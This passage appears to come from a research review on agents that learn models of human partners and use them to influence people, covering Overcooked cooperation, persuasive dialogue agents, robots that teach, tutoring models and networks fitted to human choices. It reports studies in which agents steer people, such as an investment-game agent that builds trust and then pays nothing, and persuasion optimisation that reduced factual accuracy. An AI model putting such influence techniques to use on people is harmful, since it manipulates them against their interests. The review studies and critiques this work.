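For their first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps in which two people played Overcooked for the usual reward. They recorded five more in which one player also earned a small reward, unknown to the other player, for moving ingredients to counters. The researchers then changed the goal. In one kitchen, a soup was worth double if the agent's partner delivered it, and in the other, a soup was worth double if it contained only tomatoes. They could reuse the recorded games by recalculating each step's reward under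 the new rules.

The researchers compared the offline agent with three others. One imitated all the recorded games, and another imitated only the ten with the highest rewards. The third learned in a simulator with a population of artificial partners, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. Ten people played with the agents, producing 30 games of 400 steps for each method and layout.

The offline agent earned the highest average reward in both kitchens, under both the usual rules and the new ones. Its lead over the imitators was larger under the new rules, as one would expect, since the recorded players had pursued a different goal. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent from the simulator did badly because it could not cope with partners who play poorly, while the offline agent could influence them to play differently.

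In one game, the offline agent put a plate on a counter near its partner and left to get ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this sequence did not appear in the recorded games, although its parts did, such as a cook picking up a plate by mistake and putting it down on a counter. This is good evidence that the agent combined parts of different games, but it is only one example, and the researchers don't report how often the agent did this or how often its partner responded.

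The five extra games may also have mattered more than their number suggests. In these games, one player was paid to leave ingredients on counters, and the other did not know this. The games therefore probably contained many examples of how people react to objects left within reach, perhaps more than ordinary play would have provided, even though nobody was trying to influence anyone. The study did not test an agent trained without these games.

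### A partner who changes plan during the game

The first agent chooses its actions from the current state of the kitchen alone. This is not enough if the right action depends on what the partner intends. Suppose tomato soups are worth double. The agent can stand in the way of a partner who is about to fetch onions, but this wastes time if the partner was going for tomatoes anyway. Ideally, a partner who has been blocked a few times will give up on onions, and the agent can then go back to cooking.

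In their second method, latent offline RL, Hong and colleagues let the partner's strategy change at every step, and not only between encounters as in LILI:

zₜ₊₁ ~ f(· | sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

An encoder e estimates the latent strategy from hₜ, the last four states, as a vector of eight numbers. A decoder d then uses the vector to predict the partner's action, ãₜ. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that

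maximise E[ log d(ãₜ | zₜ) ] − E[ KL( e(zₜ | hₜ) ‖ e(zₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term rewards good predictions of what the partner does, and the second discourages sudden jumps in the estimate. Conservative Q-learning then trains a value Q(s, a, z) that depends on the latent strategy z, so blocking can have a high value when the partner seems to want onions and a low value otherwise.

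The encoder sees only four states, so it can detect that the partner is now heading for the tomatoes, but not that the partner turned away from the onions three times in the last minute. The agent therefore can't distinguish a partner who has changed their mind for good from one who happens to be near the tomatoes. It can still cause a lasting change, because its training counts later rewards, but it doesn't represent the change as lasting.

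The second experiment used two open kitchens in which players could block each other, and tomato soups earned double in both. The researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps per kitchen. The same ten people as before then played with five agents, again for 30 games of 400 steps per condition:

| Agent | What it uses to choose an action | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Current state | Far below the latent and memory agents |
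| Offline RL | Current state | Far below the latent and memory agents |
| Offline LILI | Current state and a latent strategy, re-estimated every few steps | Far below the latent agent |
| Memory offline RL | Recent states | Second best |
| Latent offline RL | Current state and a latent strategy, re-estimated every step | Best |

The memory agent is the most informative comparison because it received the same information as the latent agent. It had to work out from rewards alone which parts of the recent past mattered. Hong and colleagues think that learning about the partner separately from learning how to respond makes training easier. A likely reason is that the partner's next action gives the encoder something to learn from at every step, while rewards arrive only when someone delivers a soup. This could matter a lot with just 24,000 recorded steps per kitchen.

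Offline LILI is a weaker baseline than its name suggests. Hong and colleagues had to prevent it from collecting new encounters, and they had to let its estimate change during a game. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how LILI would perform under the conditions it was designed for.

To collect the records for this experiment, the researchers told one player in each pair about the tomato bonus and told the other only that they were missing some information. They wanted to encourage the informed player to try ways of influencing the partner. The second agent therefore learned from people who were deliberately trying to influence their partners, so its success does not show that an agent can learn how to influence people from records of ordinary play. Hong and colleagues make that claim only for the first experiment.

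### Influence, practice and slow starts

An agent might earn a high reward by cooking better, without changing its partner's behaviour. Hong and colleagues checked for this in the second experiment by pairing all five agents with a script that picks up onions whatever the agent does. The five earned about the same reward, so the latent agent's advantage with people depends on having a partner who can respond.

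This control doesn't rule out that the agent adapts to people by predicting what they will do, without changing their behavior. For instance, it could fetch tomatoes whenever its partner seems busy elsewhere. Such an agent would also do better than its rivals with people, whose plans vary, but no better with a script that never varies. The greedy version of LILI, which predicts its partner but has no incentive to influence it, would have been a useful comparison. Counting how often people chose tomatoes with each agent would have been a more direct test.

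Hong and colleagues also compared the reward in the last 100 steps of each game with the reward in the first 100, and found a large increase with their own agents in both experiments. They take this as a sign that the partner changed. But each game starts with no soup ready, so the first 100 steps include time when nobody can deliver anything. For example, a team that delivers its first soup at step 60 and another every 30 steps would deliver two soups in the first 100 steps and three in the last 100, a 50% increase without either player changing.

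People also get better with practice. If the ten participants shared the games equally, each played at least 50 over the two experiments, but only three per condition. An agent they met late could benefit from what they had learned with earlier ones. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) reduced this problem in a study with 40 Overcooked players by presenting the agents in random order. Hong and colleagues do not mention randomizing the order. Practice and slow starts affect every agent, so the increase within a game would be more convincing if it were larger with their agents than with the imitators.

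Two results together make the strongest case for influence. In the plate example, a partner abandons one task for another, and the latent agent's advantage disappears with a scripted partner, who can't respond. But these results come from different experiments with different agents, and neither gives an estimate of how much of the extra reward came from influence. The study also measured only reward, so it is unclear how people felt about an agent that stood in their way.

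### From kitchens to conversations

Hong and colleagues suggested testing their findings further in dialogue, and much of the later work has studied dialogue. In a conversation, the agent's actions are its replies, and the partner's hidden state includes what they know, want and believe. Records of conversations are plentiful, but few show someone skilfully changing another person's mind over many turns.

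One solution is to train on synthetic records. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) uses a large language model to invent people with different backgrounds and preferences, and to write both successful and unsuccessful conversations with them. It then trains a much smaller model on these conversations with offline reinforcement learning. Twelve people rated their overall satisfaction with the smaller model as a teacher at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.4 for GPT-3.5, which had written the conversations. As a travel agent, the smaller model scored 4.1 and GPT-3.5 scored 3.5.

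The same study compared offline reinforcement learning with imitation of the same conversations. Reinforcement learning scored 3.7 for satisfaction in teaching and 3.4 in travel advice, while imitation scored at most 1.8 and 1.9 respectively. However, participants rated finished conversations in which the researchers had played difficult users whose behaviour was missing from the data. The researchers chose these cases because they expected stitching to help there, and they expected little difference in the average case.

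*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) started from 1,017 real conversations in which one person asked another to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. A language model read each finished conversation, found weak replies and suggested better ones. A second model then wrote how the conversation might have continued. The researchers had to train this second model on the human conversations because standard language models made the listener too agreeable. The resulting dataset was five times the size of the original.

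With simulated donors, the resulting agent raised $0.85 per conversation, compared with $0.64 for an agent trained entirely on invented conversations and $0.40 for the better of two prompted models. With 15 real people, the amounts were $0.57, $0.52 and $0.51, respectively. Each person had nine conversations, so each of the six agents in the comparison had only about 22. That puts the standard error of these differences at about 20 cents, which is too large to tell from the test with people whether the new agent was better.

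*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to estimate how likely various outcomes are if the model follows its current plan. In one example, the model plans to list a charity's achievements to a sceptical donor. The network estimates an 11% chance that the donor becomes interested and a 58% chance that the donor remains unconvinced. After receiving these estimates, the model changes its plan and addresses the donor's doubts about charities instead. A person can interpret these predictions, unlike a single value.

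This agent raised $0.87 per conversation, compared with $0.78 for the best method that searches through simulated futures. When the network gave only one overall chance of success, the agent raised $0.53, about the same as without any advice. But GPT-3.5 wrote the 2,500 training conversations and also played all the donors in the test. The results therefore show that the network learned how GPT-3.5 reacts to persuasion, and its predictions were not tested on people.

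### When simulated and real partners disagree

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, compared simulated and human partners on a task in which an agent tries to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire reaches them. Before each reply, the agent chooses one of several styles of persuasion, which it learned from earlier conversations, and a language model writes the message in that style. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the resident agrees to leave and 0 otherwise.

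It learns the value of each style through implicit Q-learning, which never uses the value of an unrecorded action during training. This method replaces the maximum in the target with V(s′), an estimate of what the better recorded actions earn. Training penalizes V more for being too low than for being too high. If half the recorded actions earn 0, half earn 1, and underestimates are penalized nine times as heavily, V settles at 0.9.

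In the first simulation, DiPS persuaded 63% of residents, while a plain language model with no training data persuaded 81%. When people played the residents, DiPS averaged 79% across characters and the plain model averaged 74%. But DiPS succeeded in only two more conversations than the plain model, 44 of 54 compared with 42 of 54.

Zhang and colleagues then made the simulated residents more resistant, based on how people had behaved, and gave DiPS more detailed instructions. DiPS now succeeded in 92% of simulated conversations and the plain model in 88%. This ordering matches the human results, but only weakly confirms them because the researchers had used those results to redesign the simulation. They have not yet tested the improved agent with people.

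The training data may also limit DiPS. Each style came from conversations with one resident, so the records provide little evidence of how a different style would have worked with the same person. Yet DiPS compares the values of all the styles when it chooses one for a new resident. Some of its failures were unrelated to the choice of style. For example, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers needed someone to send a vehicle, but the language model tended to give plausible replies without a workable plan. Human operators in an earlier study had persuaded people playing this driver 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the three automated operators together.

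A single reward at the end of a conversation also doesn't show which reply changed the outcome. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, add rewards for progress along the way and a penalty when the other person agrees and then backs out. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) probes the state of a simulated listener after every turn. Researchers can't do this to a person without asking questions, which might change the conversation.

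Ratings of a system's text can't replace measurements of what people do. Evaluators of *PersuaRL* (2026), a system for selling insurance, scored its replies on five scales, including fluency and persuasive effectiveness. These scores measure how persuasive a reply seems to a reader, who may not be the person deciding whether to buy. The system also illustrates distribution shift in dialogue, because it kept bringing up premiums and coverage in conversations about tourism.

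### Larger tests with people

The largest test of learned persuasion on real people used a simpler method than offline reinforcement learning. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with a total of 76,977 British adults. They trained a model on 56,283 recorded conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the trained model picked the one with the highest predicted persuasive effect.

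The trained model estimates how a conversation would end if it continued as the recorded ones did. Using these estimates to choose replies can therefore improve each reply, but it doesn't combine parts of different conversations into a new plan, as stitching does. This method still increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 percentage points on a 100-point scale of agreement, while imitating the most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain. It added only about 0.6 points for models that developers had already trained extensively.

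When the trained model chose the open models' replies, they became more persuasive, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The reward did not favour accuracy, and the most persuasive replies tended to contain many factual claims. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points, so learning who the partner is seems to matter less for political persuasion than it did for the cooks.

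Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used offline Q-learning on data they collected for that purpose. They asked 142 people to make a series of decisions about prescribing exercise, with four kinds of assistance, including a recommendation with an explanation and an explanation alone. They chose the kind of assistance at random each time, so the records show how each kind worked in many situations. Ordinary records, in which a helper chooses what seems best, would contain fewer such comparisons.

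From these data, the researchers trained some policies to help people make accurate decisions and others to help them learn the task. They tested the policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. In both, people made better decisions with the policies for accuracy than with any other kind of support. The policy for learning did better than the one for accuracy only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't usually enjoy demanding thought. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this limited success partly to a weak signal, since learning showed up only in questions asked after the assistance had ended, and partly to the lack of any kind of assistance that reliably helps people learn.

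## Learning how a person's understanding of a task changes

A designer can't read a partner's beliefs from a latent vector or from the value of an action. This is a serious drawback for an agent that teaches, because it has to identify what its partner gets wrong. Tian and colleagues keep the partner's beliefs readable and use a neural network only to learn how those beliefs change.

The main example is a person steering an unfamiliar robot arm with hand gestures. A short list of numbers, θ, represents the person's internal model. The designer chooses what the numbers mean, such as how far the arm moves for a given gesture or how much it lags to one side. In other tasks, θ can stand for the person's goal or preferences. A transformer predicts how θ changes as the person gains experience.

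Unlike LILI's latent vector, θ can be compared with the true value. If the person thinks the arm has no lag and the real lag is 0.15, the robot can calculate the size and direction of the mistake. θ can also change at every time step, so the robot can teach the person during a single encounter.

### Fitting the update to people's actions

Recordings show what people did but not what they believed. To connect the two, Tian and colleagues assume that people are noisily optimal, which means that they choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones:

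P(u | x, θ) ∝ exp Q(x, u; θ)

Here x is the state of the world, u is the person's action, and Q is the total reward the person expects from taking that action and acting well afterwards, if θ is right. The model also assumes that people plan with their current θ and ignore any guidance the robot might give.

With φ for the transformer's weights and θ₀ for the belief people start with, training looks for the values of φ and θ₀ that

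maximise Σ log P(uₜ | xₜ, θₜ), where θₜ₊₁ = f_φ(θ₀, x₀, …, xₜ₊₁, u₀, …, uₜ)

The sum runs over every step of every recording. LILI's encoder and decoder learn in a similar way, but training can shape that decoder freely. Here, the values of θ have meaning because a fixed action model links them to behaviour.

Solving the problem directly takes too much computation. The person's belief changes at every step, and each new belief leads to a new policy. With 50 recordings of 100 steps, the computer would have to solve 5,000 planning problems each time it adjusted the transformer's weights. It would also have to work out how each solution changes with θ, because training uses gradients.

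### A closed form for the person's policy

Tian and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that the person's view of the task has a simple form. In this view, the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, x′ = Ax + Bu, and the reward is quadratic, −xᵀCx − uᵀRu. The matrix C sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for effort.

Engineers have long known how to solve such problems. The best total reward from state x is −xᵀPx, where P satisfies the Riccati equation:

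P = C + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The best action is then −Kx, with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. Since Q is quadratic in u, exp Q is a bell curve, so the person's actions are normally distributed with mean −Kx and covariance ½(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹.

A and B represent a person's belief about the arm's physics, and C and R represent their preferences. Earlier work derived formulas for how P changes with these matrices, which makes it possible to calculate the gradients needed for training. The simplification restricts the beliefs and ways of planning that the model can represent, but not how those beliefs change.

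### Planning with the belief as part of the state

The robot then treats (x, θ) as the state of a Markov decision process. The physics determines the next x, and the transformer determines the next θ. The robot learns a policy in this model with reinforcement learning.

The arm carries out a mixture of the two commands, u = ½u_R + ½u_H, where u_R is the robot's and u_H the person's. To make the robot teach, Tian and colleagues give it the reward

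−‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ* describes the true physics. The first term penalises errors in the person's understanding, and the second penalises changes to the person's command. Some interference now can therefore be worthwhile if it corrects the person's understanding sooner.

### Simulated learners

The researchers first tested the method on simulated people, using 50 recordings for each task. The robot acted randomly in these recordings so that the transformer could learn how people respond to many different experiences.

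In two tasks, a lunar lander and a robot arm with a faulty motor, the simulated people had to learn the machine's physics. Some were gradient learners and others were threshold learners, who ignore small surprises. As the transformer got better at predicting people's actions, it also got better at predicting their beliefs. The robot taught almost as well as one that knew the true learning rule, and people learned faster with it than by practising alone or with random interference.

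In three of the four combinations of task and learner, the robot stopped intervening once the person understood the physics well enough. The exception was the threshold learner with the robot arm. As this learner's estimate improved, the surprises became too small to cause an update, so some error remained. The reward kept penalising that error, so the robot never stopped correcting the person. A reward that ignored errors below a set tolerance would let the robot stop.

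In two further tasks, people understood the arm but had an unsuitable goal or preference. In one, the person wanted to put an object in a tray but hadn't noticed that the tray was too full. In the other, the person approached a cup at an angle from which grasps tended to fail. The simulated people here were gradient or Bayesian learners. The robot's reward depended only on the task and the amount of interference, not on teaching. The robot still guided people firmly at first, because changing their minds early reduced the help they needed later. A robot that assumed people never learn pushed less at the start and eventually carried out the person's commands unchanged.

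These tests were easy for the action model because the simulated people had quadratic rewards, as the method assumes. Accurate predictions of their actions were therefore good evidence that the method had estimated their beliefs accurately.

### Teaching people to steer an arm

In a test with real people, Tian and colleagues recorded 12 participants learning to steer a robot arm and fitted one average model to all of them. Ten others then used the arm, which had a bias in one direction, to trace a diamond between four points on a table. Each of the ten worked with a robot that taught and one that didn't, for three rounds of about a minute with each, and the bias was different for each robot.

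The teaching robot began by exaggerating the bias, which made it easier to notice. Participants' own commands were closer to the best ones with this robot than without teaching (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). However, they did not feel that their performance had improved more (p = 0.689) or that they understood the arm better (p = 0.299). The researchers suggest that the rounds may have been too short for people to notice a difference.

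People may instead have reacted to the larger drift without understanding its cause. The researchers measured commands while the robot was still teaching, so the study can't show whether people kept the skill afterwards. They also didn't test a robot that exaggerated the bias according to a simple script. Such a robot might have worked just as well, so it is unclear how much the learned update contributed.

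Unlike the simulated learners, the 12 participants in the recordings had practised without help. The transformer therefore had to predict how people would respond to an exaggerated bias without any training examples of people experiencing one. The teaching worked despite this distribution shift, but the researchers could not directly check the predicted beliefs.

*AToM* (2025) criticises the approach for assuming a true value that the person's internal model should approach. The objection matters little for the arm's bias, which the robot can measure. It is stronger for preferences, where the "true" value is the one the designer gave the robot. Someone who prefers a different route to the cup may have a reason the robot doesn't know.

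### When the action model is wrong

The transformer can represent many ways of learning, but it still has to fit people's actions using the assumed policy. Tian and colleagues point out that if people are short-sighted, the transformer will learn the wrong beliefs to compensate, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways.

For example, suppose a person wants to move an arm to a target, and a command u moves it by b × u, where the true b is 1. At each step, the person wants to keep the squared distance to the target plus twice the squared command small. A far-sighted person minimizes the total over all future steps by choosing a command of 2/(b + √(b² + 8)) times the distance. A short-sighted person considers only the present command and the next distance, and chooses b/(2 + b²) times the current distance.

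The robot assumes that everyone is far-sighted. The table shows what it infers from a short-sighted person's average command.

| Person's actual belief about b | Command, as a share of the distance | Belief the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 4.06 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1.41 | 0.35 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

A far-sighted person gives gentle commands when the arm seems very responsive. The short-sighted person does so because they ignore the later benefits of getting closer, but the robot assumes they are far-sighted and infers that they overestimate the arm's responsiveness. If the person's belief about responsiveness improves from 0.5 to 1, the robot's estimate of it falls from 4.06 to 2.33. A transformer trained on data from such people could predict their average commands perfectly and still get the direction of their learning wrong.

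The robot would also teach badly. It expects someone who understands the arm to give a command of 0.5 times the distance, but a short-sighted person would not give that command whatever they believed. By its own measure, the best the robot can do is move the person's belief from the correct value of 1 to 1.41.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows in simulations that such errors can be severe when a robot infers what people want. In one simulation, a short-sighted person walks towards a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A robot that assumes noisy optimality concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same. In some cases, the robot would have done better to infer nothing than to assume that systematically biased people were noisily optimal. But it often did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong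 strength.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found a similar pattern for the learning rule. A simulated robot watched a learner and had to identify the right reward function among 25, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the robot assumed that the learner's behaviour was fixed, the probability it assigned to the right function barely rose above 4%. When it allowed for learning, that probability often reached 20% or more, even with a wrong setting for how the learner updated. But the robot had the right model of how the learner chose actions, so this result doesn't cover the error in the example with the arm.

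More general theory gives mixed support for using approximate models. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), a small error in the model of a person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

One response is to assume less about the learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the learner's average loss, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action is best for the person by copying their latest choice, but the paper proves that no method can reliably recover how much the person values each action.

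An observer can recover those values by assuming that the learner becomes noisily optimal over time, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β sets how consistent the choices are. For example, if someone chooses thrillers twice as often as comedies, the inferred difference in reward is 0.69 when β = 1 but 0.35 when β = 2. The inferred size of the preference therefore depends on both the data and the assumed β.

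### Personal estimates of skill

Tian and colleagues name personalised learning models as a next step. *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) estimates what each person knows, but uses the same learning rule for everyone. Participants wore a robotic glove and moved a cursor by bending their fingers, without knowing how 20 joint angles controlled it. A model of motor learning describes how practice changes a person's estimate of this mapping. The computer tracks that estimate with a particle filter, as Mun and colleagues' controller does, weighting many guesses by how well they fit. It then chooses the next target by planning four trials ahead.

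The 36 participants formed three equal groups. Those with planned targets learned 80% of the mapping in 109 fewer trials than those with random targets, and in 80 fewer than those who always practised their worst target next. But this measure of learning came from the particle filter, so it depends on the same model used to choose the targets. The straightness of people's movements is more independent evidence. People needed about 50 trials with planned targets to reach the strictest standard of straightness, and 79 with random ones. The advantage over practising the worst target was not significant on this measure.

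The planner used the same learning parameters for everyone in the planned group, averaged from the 12 people with random targets. In simulations, Kamboj and colleagues planned for one participant using another's parameters. Learning suffered more when the planner looked further ahead, because the planner then relied more on the wrong model. Choosing targets with some randomness reduced the harm.

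In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) estimate which situations are good for learning by how much better a student performs in them with help than without it. An assistant then steers the student towards situations where this gap is large, while also taking performance into account. They do not model the student's beliefs, and they regard linear-quadratic student models as a strong assumption.

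In a racing simulator, 30 people drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. Lap times improved about five times as much with this assistant as with one that simply mixed in expert steering. Compared with people who used the new assistant, those who practised alone improved their lap times more, but they had over twice as many collisions during practice, and their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's. In a parking task with 30 other people, the new assistant's advantage appeared mainly when the car started at an unfamiliar angle.

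The method doesn't infer a student's beliefs, so it can't get them wrong, but it also can't show what the student has misunderstood. It also relies on the assumption that people learn most where help makes the biggest difference. Help might make a big difference at a corner that only an expert can take, even though a beginner would learn little there.

### Tutoring systems

Tutoring programs face the same problem when they infer knowledge from answers. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) describes two approaches. Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each skill as either learned or not, and its parameters are the probabilities that a student already knows the skill, learns it, slips or guesses. Deep knowledge tracing replaces these interpretable parameters with a latent vector, which predicts answers better but can't be interpreted.

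The chances of slipping and guessing together form an action model. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of knowing a skill, and students without it guess correctly 20% of the time. After a wrong answer, the chance that the student knows the skill falls to 11% if students who know it slip 10% of the time, but only to 27% if they slip 30% of the time. A tutor that underestimates how often students slip will reteach material the student already knows.

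Unlike Tian and colleagues, Zhou, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive, scalable and interpretable knowledge tracing on structured domains*, write the formula for learning and forgetting by hand and use a neural network to estimate each student's traits. One trait is the forgetting rate α. After τ days without practice, the gap between a student's knowledge and its long-term level shrinks to a fraction e^(−ατ) of its initial size. After a week, 50% of the gap remains for a student with α = 0.1 and 12% for one with α = 0.3, so the second student needs to review sooner.

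On three datasets from online mathematics courses, this model predicted students' next ten answers better than the deep models did, except when the deep models had data from more than 60,000 students. The estimated forgetting rates also helped predict how much performance would change after a break. A readable formula can therefore help when data are scarce, though these tests covered only school mathematics.

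Other recent tutors use more evidence than right and wrong answers. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one for a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. A language model assesses students' conversations with a chatbot and their attempted solutions, and a particle filter turns these assessments into a continuous estimate of knowledge. This could help distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding, if the language model's assessments are sound.

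*DIKT* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) lets a teacher change the estimated state of a student's skills, or the time spent learning, and see how the model's predictions change. Those predictions depend on the model's assumptions about learning, so a teacher would still need to try extra practice with students to find out whether it helps.

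## Neural models of human learning, and readable rules drawn from them

Zhou and colleagues found that a formula for forgetting can predict students' answers better than deep networks when data are scarce. Psychologists and neuroscientists have made many similar comparisons on simpler tasks, in which people or animals learn to choose between a few options. They fit explicit learning rules and neural networks to the same choices and check which predicts new choices better. One group has also used its networks to steer people, which directly tests whether learned dynamics can be used to influence them.

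### A bandit task and two ways to model it

In a two-armed bandit task, a person repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and each press either gives a reward or doesn't. One button is usually rewarded more often than the other. The person has to learn which one, and the better button may change during the task.

The most common explicit model is Q-learning, used here to describe a person and not to train an agent. The person has a value Q(a) for each button a. After pressing a and receiving the reward r, the person updates it:

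Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1, and r − Q(a) is the difference between the reward and what the person expected. The person then chooses button a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where β again sets how consistent the choices are.

For example, suppose both buttons have a value of 0.4, α is 0.3 and β is 3. If pressing the left button gives a reward of 1, its value rises to 0.58 and the chance of pressing it again rises from 50% to 63%. If it gives no reward, its value falls to 0.28 and the chance falls to 41%. Whenever α and β are positive, a reward cannot lower the chance of repeating a choice.

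A recurrent neural network replaces the two values with a vector of internal numbers, x, and the update formula with a flexible function F:

xₜ = F(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

A final layer turns xₜ into a probability for each button. Training adjusts the weights to maximise Σ log P(aₜ) over the recorded choices, so the network learns to predict which buttons people press, whether or not those presses earn them anything. In a model of repeated interaction, x would be the latent strategy and F the adaptation dynamics, but here both operate on single choices rather than whole encounters.

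### Patterns that Q-learning missed

Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, recorded 101 people (34 with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy) pressing two buttons to earn snacks. Each person played 12 blocks of 40 seconds. The better button earned a snack with probability 0.25, 0.125 or 0.08, depending on the block, and the other with probability 0.05.

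All three groups pressed the better button more often. But a reward made the healthy and the depressed participants less likely to press the same button again, which is the opposite of what Q-learning predicts. A network trained on their choices reproduced this effect.

The researchers then gave the network sequences of choices and rewards they had designed, to see what its predictions depended on. In these predictions, a reward was less likely to prompt a switch if the same button had already given several rewards. People therefore left the poor button more readily than the good one, which explains how they could switch after rewards and still find the better button. The recorded choices showed the same pattern.

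The researchers also tried a regression on past choices and rewards, and a more flexible version of Q-learning that keeps several values for each button and updates them at different speeds. Both models captured the switching after rewards. But participants with depression or bipolar disorder also tended to alternate evenly, for instance pressing one button three times and then the other three times. Neither model reproduced these longer alternations, even when the flexible Q-learning model kept ten values for each button. The network did. In all three groups, it also predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than any other model.

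The networks' better predictions did little to help identify which group a person belonged to. The researchers assigned each person to the group whose model fitted them best. This was correct for 52% of people with the networks, 50% with the flexible version of Q-learning and 46% with the regression. Guessing would have been correct about a third of the time.

### Steering people with a fitted network

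Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used such networks to influence people. They first fitted a network to records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions and froze its weights. They then trained an ego agent by reinforcement learning, using the network to simulate a person, and tested the agent on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network took each new person's actual choices as input during testing, and the agent used the network's internal state as its representation of that person.

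The first task comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) set up in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to compare psychological principles with quantitative models as ways of influencing choices. A person chooses between two options 100 times. Before each choice, the agent decides whether each option carries a reward, and the person receives a reward only if the option they pick carries one. The agent tries to make the person favour a target option, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option.

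In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common signal and hold back when they saw a rare one. The rare signal made up 10% of 350 trials, and the agent timed it to cause mistakes. This agent received no information about the person's responses.

The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The investment tripled in value and went to the agent, which decided how much to pay back. One version of the agent tried to earn as much as possible, and another tried to make the two players' total earnings equal.

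| Task | People whose records trained the network | People the agent met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 484 | 157 | People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split |
| Common and rare signals | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when signals came in random order |
| Investment game | 232 | 209 (selfish agent), 155 (fair agent) | The selfish agent earned more than random repayments did, and the fair agent left a smaller gap in earnings |

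All these effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The agents' methods were also understandable in hindsight. When people chose between two options, the agent rewarded the target at first. Once the person had settled on it, the agent assigned rewards to the other option, which the person was then unlikely to choose. In simulations, when people tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other option, the agent adapted by placing the other option's rewards on the trials just after those tries. In the investment game, the selfish agent repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments, and paid back nothing in the last round.

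These experiments show that a model fitted to ordinary behaviour can be used to influence people whose behaviour was not in its data. The conditions were favourable, though, because each task had only a few possible actions and hundreds of people had provided records. The repayments in the investment game's records were also random, so the records showed how people react to both generous and mean repayments. Buçinca and colleagues' random choice of assistance had a similar benefit.

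The network also overestimated how often the agent would succeed. In simulation, the agent got the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time, 6.4 points more than real people did. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the records may have differed from those in the test. Planning may also have amplified the network's errors, as it did for the table-clearing robot. When the researchers applied the same procedure to 1,000 simulated Q-learners, the network's forecast of 73.8% was very close to the actual result of 73.4%.

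The researchers also tested each agent on the type of learner it wasn't trained for. The agent trained for people got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the agent trained for Q-learners got the network model of people to choose it 58.1% of the time. This suggests that an agent needs a model close to its real partner. It doesn't show that an explicit rule would have failed with people, because the Q-learners used parameters from the earlier competition paper and the 58.1% figure comes from a simulation.

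### Three meanings of interpretability

Dezfouli and colleagues steered people without needing to know what the network's internal numbers stood for. A designer who wants to check a partner model before using it needs to understand more about the model. Calling it "interpretable" doesn't specify what the designer can understand about it.

A model has a readable state if the quantities it keeps between choices have a known meaning. Q-learning has a readable state, and so does Tian and colleagues' model, in which the designer chooses what θ represents but a transformer updates it. A model has a readable update if a person can follow how an experience changes that state. Q-learning's update is readable because it is one line of arithmetic.

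A faithful explanation of one prediction identifies what caused the model to predict a particular choice. Researchers can find such an explanation even when they cannot interpret the model's state or update. For example, they can remove one past reward from a network's input and measure how much the prediction changes. If the predicted probability of pressing left falls from 70% to 40%, that reward affected the prediction. But this explains only one case, and the same reward might have no effect after a different history.

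All three kinds of interpretability describe the model, which can still be inaccurate about people. Q-learning, for example, is interpretable in all three senses, but it incorrectly described how rewards affected people in the snack task.
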